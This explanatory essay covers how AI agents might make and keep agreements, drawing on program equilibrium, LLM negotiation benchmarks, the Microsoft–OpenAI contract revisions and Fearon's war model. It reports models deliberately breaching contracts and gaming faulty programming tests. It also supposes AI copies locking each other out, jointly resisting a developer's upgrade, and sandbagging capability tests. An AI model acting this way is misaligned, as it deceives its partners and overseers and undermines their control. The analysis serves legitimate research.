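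AI agents have a clear advantage in speed. Two programs that deal with each other every second, and expect to continue, have a δ of almost exactly 1 between deals. The greater risk to their agreements is unnoticed cheating. If B notices only a fraction p of A's breaches, the copies' agreement needs a δ of at least 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 if B notices half of them and 0.91 if it notices a tenth. If B notices every breach but only ten deals later, δ must be at least 0.93. Fast agents can easily meet these conditions, but not if a breach could stay hidden for millions of deals, or if one theft were so large that the thief no longer needed future deals.

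### Programs that read each other

Software agents might keep an agreement even if they meet only once. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's code before it acts.

Suppose A hands in a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If B hands in the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If B hands in anything else, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair is an equilibrium even if the players never meet again. B can't break its word later, because its only choice is which program to hand in, and A's program responds to that choice.

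Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. Some of these outcomes favour one side, so the players still have to bargain over which one to choose. Joint defection is also one of these outcomes, because a player who expects the other to submit "always defect" can do no better than to submit the same.

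A rule that demands identical text is fragile, because one extra space in B's program would make both sides defect, and two companies writing separately would never produce the same program. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues described programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them, however its text is written. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a simpler design that simulates the other program and copies its move. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance, say 5%, of cooperating without running the simulation. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates this way, and each program above it does the same. A program that always defects would exploit that 5%, but it would average only 1.2, compared with the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

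All these designs assume that the program A reads is the one that will act. If B can show A one program and run another, A can't learn what B will do by reading the first. Tennenholtz's players rely on the computer that runs both programs, so they still need an enforcer, although it only has to run the code it receives and never has to judge who broke an agreement. B must also be unable to undo the result, for example by taking the machine back by force.

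A also has to understand what it reads. Today's AI models consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from them what a model will do. If A and B were copies of the same model, they could at least check that their numbers match and then use the identical-text rule, even though each wants the computer for itself. They would also have to compare their instructions and memories, because these affect what a model does. The drawback of opening all this to inspection is that B could look up the worst offer A would accept.

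Agents could avoid much of this by submitting a short program written for one deal and keeping their own code private. Like the successor in Dai's merger, a program built for the purpose would be easier to check than an existing AI. The successor takes over everything its makers own, but this program would need to control only the computer's timetable. It would have to be simple enough for both sides to check, so it could cover only the situations they had thought of.

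## Language-model agents that write their own contracts

Tennenholtz's players commit themselves by submitting a program. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also bargain in ordinary words, and researchers have begun to test whether they reach useful agreements and keep them. In most tests, researchers tell each model to pursue only its own score, so two copies of the same model have different goals, as A and B do.

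### Coloured chips and promises to pay later

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a 4×4 board from one corner to the opposite one. The two corners are green, seven squares are red and seven are blue. A player gives up a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and 2 green ones. A player that gets across scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves 10 chips, so if each player supplies the chips for its own moves, each can score at most 70, for a total of 140.

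The layout determines how much the players need each other. On 20 of the boards, each player can cross alone, and on another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can cross alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

Players can promise to pay for each other's squares later. Suppose Red pays for two of Blue's squares early on, and Blue promises to do the same for Red near the end. Once Blue needs no more red chips, it loses 5 points for each chip it spends keeping its promise and gains nothing in return.

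Six models, none of them still current, played against copies of themselves: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3. All six had the same instructions to act selfishly. They failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, but Haiku 4.5 failed to keep only 1% and the smaller Qwen model 94%.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In a coded tile contract, the players agree who will provide the chips for which squares, another model turns the terms into a short list, and the game moves the chips automatically. In a coded points contract, each player promises to give the other up to 20 of its own points if it gets across. A natural-language contract also covers squares but isn't turned into code. Instead, a judge model rereads the negotiation at every move and decides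 whether the agreement applies.

| Arrangement | Joint score, share of maximum | Both players cross | Both beat what they could score alone (boards where only Blue needs help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Coded tile contract | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Coded points contract | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Natural-language contract | 75% | 57% | 9% |

The points contract works like the reward transfers between learning agents, because it gives Red a reason to help Blue across. But Red's promises to supply the chips were still unenforced, and the results barely changed. Carrying out the deal automatically worked better than rewarding the models for carrying it out themselves. In a version of the game where players swap chips on the spot, the tile contract raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. This fits the idea that the contract is mainly useful when there is a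 delay between making a promise and keeping it.

Enforcement can help even the player that breaks its promises. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen model on boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. A coded tile contract raised Qwen's score to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5.

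### Why the stronger player gained nothing

On the boards where only Blue needed help, coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Red has a good outside option. If one of the shortest routes is entirely red, Red can score 70 alone, which is half of the joint maximum.

If each player pays for one of the other's squares, Red spends a chip on Blue and saves one on its own route, so it still scores 70, while Blue goes from 0 to 70. Red has no selfish reason to sign that contract, because it gains only if Blue covers more squares than Red does. If Blue covers two and Red covers one, Red scores 75 and Blue 65, and both do better than they would alone.

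To get that deal, Red has to give up its all-red route and plan another through two blue squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models miss such opportunities and settle for an even exchange. On these boards, 49% of the tile contracts gave both players the same number of squares.

A points contract lets Red ask for points directly. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for help that Blue couldn't do without, and got 18. Across these boards, GPT-4.1 playing Red was promised a net 12.9 points when it could see Blue's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't. But Blue hands over the points only if it gets across. In the main experiment, pairs of GPT-4.1 bargained well but then failed to do what would have earned them the points, so they never turned a points contract into a result that both preferred to playing alone.

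### An incomplete contract that looked complete

Natural-language contracts did worst on the boards where each player needed the other. Both players crossed in 46% of games with such a contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded tile contract. The judge's errors don't explain the low rate, since it made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves.

Under either kind of tile contract, the agents covered about 2.6 of the four squares they needed per game and had to arrange the rest during play. Agents with a natural-language contract made fewer than half as many offers as those with a coded one. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with a coded contract. They behaved as if their incomplete contract were complete. The short list of squares in a coded contract may have made the gaps easier to notice.

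Most models played each board only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. When GPT-4.1 played each board five times, the ranking of the contracts did not change.

### A catering contract that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic agreement than a contract over chips, which involves little uncertainty. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments, then carry out the contract over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even weeks. In most settings, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may not arrive and stock may spoil, and only the caterer sees these problems. Neither side can renegotiate, and there is no court.

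The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They are much newer than the CT-Bench models, though all three companies have released newer ones since. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. In the hardest setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Even in that setting, a simple program that starts with a high demand and gradually lowers it could find such contracts.

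None of the 159 contracts included a contingency clause for deliveries that fell short. For example, if spoiled tomatoes leave the caterer one pizza short, a clause could let it send two pastas instead, deliver the pizza the following week or accept a smaller payment. The models added such clauses when a prompt suggested them, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil, so forgetting to include them was only part of the problem.

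To study breaches separately from bargaining, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 contracts generated by an optimiser. The partner was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it. These are the shares of episodes in which each model broke the contract first:

| Model | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

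GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment, which falls due after the final delivery, when the caterer can no longer respond. This is another case of the problem of a known end date. Withholding the payment left the model about 6% better off than a customer that kept its word.

When the customer pays early, the caterer is tempted to stop delivering. In one of the test contracts, the customer pays $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6 for six deliveries. Each delivery needs about $24 of ingredients at average prices, before any losses. After the second payment, the caterer has received $130 and still owes four deliveries, which will cost at least $96 and bring in only $50 more, so it would be at least $46 better off if it stopped. Sajja and colleagues describe a Claude Opus 5 caterer that delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. Paying later would mostly shift the temptation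 to the customer, who would have more to withhold.

Some breaches were mistakes. Another model read the reasoning behind the breaches and classified 94% of the customers' as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. Gemini's caterers mostly broke contracts because they ran short of cash or ingredients. But the models broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when they had a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the breaches.

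Short additions to the prompt sharply reduced breach rates, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One was an instruction to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side did so first. Another was a statement that this was a repeated game and that a breach could lead to the loss of future contracts. With both additions, customers earned roughly as much as the honest program, while caterers earned substantially less, possibly because they bought too many spare ingredients to avoid falling short. No later contracts followed, so the second addition tested how the models respond to the belief that future contracts are at stake.

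The story around the contract also mattered. Sajja and colleagues retold one setting as a contract for AI computing services, keeping the structure but multiplying every sum by 1,000. Claude Opus 5's average rate of unprovoked breach, across both roles and several kinds of partner, rose from 32% to 57%.

### Repeated games, reputation and mediators

Future dealings with the same partner give a selfish agent a better reason to keep its word than a sentence in a prompt does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated interaction with other ways to support cooperation in four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so cheating gains 1 immediately but loses an expected 4 later if the partner stops cooperating for good.

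The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), GPT-4o and a small Qwen 3 model. Newer models have since replaced them all. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0% is everyone defecting and 100% is everyone cooperating, they reached 7% in a single round and 59% when they kept the same partner.

The figure dropped to 32% when partners changed every round and each player could see its partner's recent moves. It was only 23% when the record also showed what earlier partners had done, although in theory the longer record should help, because it lets players tell a cheat from an agent that refused to cooperate with a cheat. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so they would have been poor members of a boycott like the one Greif attributes to the Maghribi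 traders.

With a mediator, the models reached 70%. Each player could let the mediator, a third party that followed a public rule, choose its move. The rule might be to cooperate if both players had handed over their moves and to defect otherwise. This works like a merger that lasts for one decision. Contracts with enforced payments did best, at 80%, but the gains were uneven. Gemini without reasoning earned more than it would have under full cooperation, while Claude earned little more than half of what full cooperation would have given it.

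Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Cooperation rose to at least 99% with repeated dealing, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without any of them. Competition between selfish agents can therefore favour cooperation if the rules reward it, though the simulated users could choose among only six models.

Longer memories may not help agents cooperate in practice. In *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), copies of small open models played each other for 200 rounds. Showing them the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models before training on example answers, about 8 points after that training, and about 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. A longer record keeps past cheating visible, but it may also give an agent more old offences to retaliate against.

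Other tests of repeated play also give mixed results. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more when they kept the same partner, while a group of models including Llama and Gemma cooperated slightly less. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that repetition didn't systematically raise cooperation, but it measured cooperation in the last round, when a selfish player has the least reason to cooperate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and found that each cooperated either far more than people usually do or not at all. Because models can differ this much, an average over several of them is a poor guide to how any one will behave.

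### A selfish role and a lasting goal

The prompt in CT-Bench begins, "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score." The model carries nothing, including its score, from one game to the next. This setup is a reasonable test of how an agent behaves when a company tells it to get the best deal it can. Such an agent will often break an unenforced contract when it benefits from doing so, and how often depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

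An agent with a lasting goal of its own, such as securing resources for years to come, might behave better in these tests. It could give up a $6 saving to protect its reputation, then break its word once the prize was large enough. None of these games lets an agent build trust over many contracts and then betray it when the stakes are high enough.

An agent that really wanted only its own gain might also behave worse. Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all its promises despite its selfish role, presumably because it was trained to be honest. A truly selfish agent might lack that restraint, and it would have no reason to obey an instruction to honour the contract unless obeying served its goal. Where the game enforced a contract, the players also had no way to attack the enforcer or hide their chips. The breach rates in these tests therefore don't set a minimum or a maximum for agents with lasting goals.

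### Cheating that spreads through a team

A group that relies on its members to keep agreements also depends on how they react when they see someone cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had no contracts and no instructions to be selfish. Each had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The rules required agents to report a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it.

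Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. In teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work. In a later experiment, seeing an accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in the contract tests, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

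Rejecting or penalising a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both signals permission and shows agents how to pass the test. This could be a problem for boycotts, which need members to hear about every breach. A record that names the cheat without showing the method might be safer, though Vaid didn't test one.

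Honest agents could stop much of the spread of cheating by warning their teammates before the system accepted the cheat. In teams with one cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Starting a new conversation removed most of the habit. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The rate was 39% when a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's written notes.

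## Microsoft and OpenAI: a contract between partners whose relative power changed

The models in these tests were as capable at the end of a contract as at the beginning. But over several years, one partner can become much stronger than the other and want better terms, as happened with Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory that needed Microsoft's money and computers. By 2026 it could choose between rival suppliers, and the two companies had rewritten their agreement three times in fifteen months.

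### Computers in exchange for technology

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to run its services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (computers that customers rent over the internet). In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling new technology (Microsoft, 2019). OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing power, but building a product to earn it would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead.

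Microsoft gave up other options to do this. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the decision a "one-way door" when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to the technology news site GeekWire, he said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams.

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had put Microsoft's operating system on its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft eventually became the more powerful company. Nadella testified that he therefore wanted access to OpenAI's technology and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own expertise. A licence to a partner's technology improves an investor's outside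 option, because the investor still has something to sell if the partners quarrel.

Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without telling Nadella in advance, according to The Next Web. Altman soon returned, and he and other OpenAI insiders asked for Nadella's opinion of possible new directors. Nadella objected to two who had ties to Microsoft's competitors, but he testified that the board could have ignored him. According to Redmond Channel Partner's (2026) summary of his account, the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology without operational control.

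### A clause for the day OpenAI succeeded

The 2019 deal covered only "pre-AGI" technology. The contract, which became public during Musk's lawsuit, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built one, as CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* explains.

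Besides its use in bargaining, the AGI clause served OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everybody, which OpenAI could hardly do if one company owned the commercial rights. But the clause also meant that Microsoft could lose its rights just as they became most valuable, based on a declaration by OpenAI, which would gain from ending them.

Suppose a data centre costs Microsoft 100 and its licence lets it earn 30 a year there for six years. If the licence is secure, Microsoft builds the centre because it will earn 180. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that OpenAI declares AGI before that year's income arrives, Microsoft can expect to earn only about 89, so it doesn't build. OpenAI loses the computing power even if it never intended to use the clause.

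The partners seem to have recognized the difficulty. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that their 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This made the clause less dangerous for Microsoft, since by the time it applied, the investors would be close to receiving everything they were due. The partners could still disagree about whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because no accountant can check a forecast of what a system could earn.

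### Three revisions in fifteen months

The companies announced changes in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026:

| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, though they ship first on Azure |
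| Microsoft's licence | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Who declares AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, but independent experts must confirm it | Payments no longer depend on it |
| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Continues until the experts confirm AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft pays nothing |

In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

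The October revision was much larger. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Microsoft supported the change and received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). Earlier agreements had capped what Microsoft could earn from its investment, but the new shares had no cap. OpenAI could also no longer decide on its own that it had reached AGI, because a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim (Fortune, 2025).

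The Decoder reports that the old terms had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently until 2030. It could now do so, alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before anyone declared AGI, its models would have to stay within a limit on computing power that was well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

After four months, a gap in the new terms caused trouble. On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion. The same day, in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said that their relationship had not changed. Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, which treats each request separately. The Amazon deal centred on a "stateful" service, which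 keeps track of earlier work.

Nobody outside the companies can say which side of that line Frontier was on, and Microsoft apparently had doubts too. Three weeks later it was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). The October contract had divided OpenAI's products into those that other programs call directly and everything else, but a platform for agents can be used either way. The contract was incomplete in the ordinary sense, even though both companies could afford excellent lawyers.

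Microsoft never sued, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes. The two companies settled the matter on 27 April. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a total that GeekWire, citing The Information, puts at $38 billion. OpenAI (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

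Microsoft and OpenAI expected their relative power to change, but they have since dropped almost every term they wrote for that event, including the limit on Microsoft's own research, the cap on its returns and OpenAI's sole right to declare AGI. The remaining terms, which give Microsoft a licence with a fixed end date and a share of OpenAI's value, are simpler and don't require anyone to decide whether a machine counts as AGI.

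### Courts, shares and mutual dependence

No court ruled on the agreement, but the possibility of a lawsuit probably affected the bargaining. If OpenAI had expected to win easily, it would have had less reason to let Microsoft stop paying a revenue share. Neither company has said how much the reported threat mattered.

Outsiders can also use the legal system that partners rely on. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed the October conversion. Musk then asked the court to undo the conversion and award up to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Microsoft still reported a 27% stake in its accounts for the year to June 2026.

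Shares gave Microsoft a reason to tolerate OpenAI's growing independence. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so it values each unit of OpenAI's profit at 0.27 of a unit of its own. Suppose a deal with Amazon earns OpenAI 400 but costs Microsoft 100 in lost cloud business. Microsoft's share of the profit is 108, which leaves it with a net gain of 8. If the deal earned OpenAI only 300, Microsoft would lose 19, but OpenAI would still want to sign it because it has no stake in Microsoft's profit.

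Microsoft's shares carry little control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the company at the conversion, slightly less than Microsoft. Microsoft therefore shares in the profits, while the foundation has most of the residual control rights.

The two also need each other's business. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to the Polish site CentrumXP. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. OpenAI warned in a document prepared for investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as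 a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* adds that a spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure.

Microsoft and OpenAI have both been working to depend less on each other. OpenAI can turn to Amazon, and in June 2026 Microsoft presented advanced models of its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes these models as a way for Microsoft to rely less on OpenAI. Better alternatives also make a partner's growth less threatening, since neither company would be ruined if the other left.

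### When the declining side attacks

States whose relative power is changing have no court to turn to. James Fearon's 1995 paper traces many wars to commitment problems. It includes a model of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

A rising side, R, and a declining side, D, share a prize that yields 1 in every period, such as the income from a province. R would win a fight with probability p1 in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, in any later period. The winner keeps the whole prize forever, and fighting costs D a one-time amount c. Both sides value one unit received next period at δ today, so the whole prize is worth 1/(1 − δ).

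D wins an immediate war with probability 1 − p1, so attacking is worth

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c.

If D waits, R can try to keep the peace by letting D have the prize for now, but the most it can give in the first period is the whole 1. After that R is stronger. It can take everything above what D could get by fighting at the new odds, so D expects only (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c from the second period on. Waiting is therefore worth at most

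1 + δ·[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c].

D attacks if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling what they have in common gives

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

Let δ be 0.9, p1 be 0.4 and c be 1, so that the whole prize is worth 10. The result then depends on how strong R is about to become:

| | p2 = 0.7 | p2 = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| δp2 − p1 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| c(1 − δ)² | 0.01 | 0.01 |
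| D's value from attacking now | 5 | 5 |
| D's value from waiting, at most | 2.8 | 5.05 |
| Outcome | D attacks | Peace |

In the first case, if fighting also takes 1 from R, R expects only 3 from a war. Both sides would be better off if D got 6 and R got 4 without one. R would gladly promise this split, but D knows that from the second period on, R could push D down to 20% of the prize. So D attacks, although R has done nothing wrong yet and both sides agree about the odds.

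Raising the cost of war has a limited effect because it discourages D from attacking today but also weakens D's threat to fight tomorrow, which lets R take more from D later. With p2 at 0.7, D still attacks when c is 3, because fighting is worth 3 to D and waiting is worth only 1. The cost has to reach 5, half the value of the prize, before D would rather wait.

### Why a slow rise is safer

Robert Powell argued in a 2006 paper that several apparently different commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. To keep the peace, R can offer only what it has before the shift is complete. If the shift happens within one period, R can offer only that period's prize, which may be too little.

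Suppose R's chance of winning still rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but in six steps of 0.05. Each step is small enough to pass Fearon's test. R can keep the peace by giving D 95% of the prize in the first period, 90% in the second, and so on down to 70% in the sixth. After that, D gets 20% forever. D can see this drop coming, but by the time it arrives, D has received most of what it would have expected to gain from war. In total, D gets 5, the same as it would have expected from attacking at the start, and R gets the other 5 instead of 3.

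D ends up just as weak in the slow case as in the fast one, and no court has to enforce R's promises. At each step, R gives D only enough to make it willing to wait one more period.

### Why Microsoft had no war to start

Microsoft resembles D in that its chief executive could see in 2022 that a smaller partner might outgrow it. But Microsoft could not have seized OpenAI's technology and kept it, because a court would have ordered it to stop. The nearest equivalents to an attack were to sue, refuse to invest or withhold computers, and each would have lowered the value of Microsoft's own stake.

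Fearon's model also fixes the prize at 1 whoever wins, so D loses whatever R gains. OpenAI's growth, by contrast, increased the total value the companies had to divide. A 27% share of a business that has quadrupled in value is worth more than the whole business was before. A company whose share is secure therefore has a strong reason to let its partner grow.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to change the terms, whereas R can take a larger part of the prize once it is strong enough. To be free to use other clouds, OpenAI had to commit to $250 billion of Azure services and later give up the revenue share Microsoft had been paying it. It's also hard to say which company was declining, because Microsoft lost its exclusive rights but gained permission to compete, and its revenue from OpenAI was rising quickly.

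All of this depends on courts that are stronger than either company. The case is good evidence that contracts and shares can survive a large change in bargaining power while both partners are subject to the law, but it provides little evidence about partners that might become too powerful for a court to control.

### Agents that improve at different rates

Suppose copies A and B share their computer peacefully, and A's developer announces an upgrade for tomorrow. Either copy could try to lock the other out permanently. A would succeed with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 after the upgrade. If a day's use of the computer is worth 1 and the other numbers are the same as before, B tries to lock A out tonight.

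AI agents are in one way more exposed to this problem than states, because their relative power may shift in a single step. A developer can replace a model overnight, while a country may need decades to overtake its rival. Bargaining more often doesn't help, because if the copies divided the machine's time every second and the upgrade took one second, A would have only a second of computing time to offer B as compensation. The same problem would arise between people and AI systems about to overtake them.

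A may not welcome the upgrade either. If it doesn't regard the new version as itself, it is about to lose the computer too. The two old copies would then share an interest in stopping the developer.

One remedy is for A to pay in advance. B expects 5 from attacking and at most 2.8 from waiting, so A needs to hand over another 2.2 today. A can afford this if it has savings, and it would still end up with 5 instead of the 3 it expects from a fight. But the payment must be something A can't take back when it is stronger. A could take back a second computer in the same room, but not money that B has already spent on electricity.

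A could also give B the upgrade. If both improve equally, A's chance of winning stays at 0.4 and B has no reason to hurry. A again gets 5 instead of 3. Microsoft's licence had a similar effect because it gave Microsoft the right to use the models that made OpenAI stronger. Sharing works for improvements that one agent can copy to another, but not if A's advantage comes from a larger data centre.

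Fixing the shares now is difficult, even though B would accept slightly more than half of the machine's time forever. After the upgrade, A could push B down to 20% by threatening to fight, and would gain about 0.3 a day, worth 3 in total. The shares hold only if A would lose more than 3 by breaking them. An enforcer could fine A more than 3, but it would have to remain stronger than A after the upgrade, and agents that improve quickly may become stronger than their enforcers as well as their partners.

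Shares can also lose value without anyone breaking a contract. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent fundraising rounds, but this dilution need not have cost Microsoft any money. If a company worth 100 sells new shares for 20 in cash, an owner's 32.5% becomes about 27% of 120, which is still worth 32.5. But if an insider gets the same new shares for 10, the value of the owner's stake falls to 29.8. A weaker agent that holds shares in a stronger one therefore needs a say over new share issues, or the right to buy a proportional part of them at the same price.

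The copies could use a hostage, something valuable that A loses if it breaks the agreement. For example, A might deposit 3.5 with a third party that returns it in instalments. The hostage must stay valuable to A after the upgrade. OpenAI's reliance on Azure once gave Microsoft similar leverage, which weakened when OpenAI found other suppliers. Software is a particularly poor hostage because A can keep a copy.

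A merger before the upgrade would avoid these difficulties. B would accept any weight that gave it more than 5 of the total of 10, and A would accept any that gave it more than 3. Once the successor owned the machine, neither copy would have any bargaining power. But A would agree only because B threatened to attack. If B hadn't heard about the upgrade, A would do better to say nothing and wait.

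The remaining possibility is to slow the growth. With these numbers, B can tolerate a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.4 to about 0.455 in one period, so a developer could release the upgrade in stages. B also has to believe that each stage is as small as the developer claims. If the developer promises a rise to 0.45, B attacks anyway if it thinks there is even a 3% chance that the true figure is 0.7. If the developer promises a rise to only 0.42, B waits even if it sees a 12% chance of the same deception. Inspections can therefore be less accurate when growth is slower.

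Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect because chips and electricity are hard to hide. The October 2025 agreement used it to limit the models Microsoft could build with OpenAI's technology. But an agent can also improve by using better methods on the same chips. To detect that, an inspector would have to test what the agent can do, and an agent that expects to gain from looking weak has an incentive to do badly on the test.

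## The proposal that AI systems should own property and sign contracts

An AI system must own something before it can pay a rival in advance or leave something valuable with a third party as security. Under current law, no AI system owns anything. Whoever owns the software also owns what it earns, and may copy, change or delete the software. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form binding contracts that no person has read, but the parties to those contracts are the people or companies using the programs. An AI can't sue a customer who breaks a promise to it, and its owner can take any money the customer pays.

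In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that violent conflict between humans and AIs is more likely if AIs lack basic legal rights. They would let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations already can. Their case depends only on whether AIs respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

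### Why both sides attack

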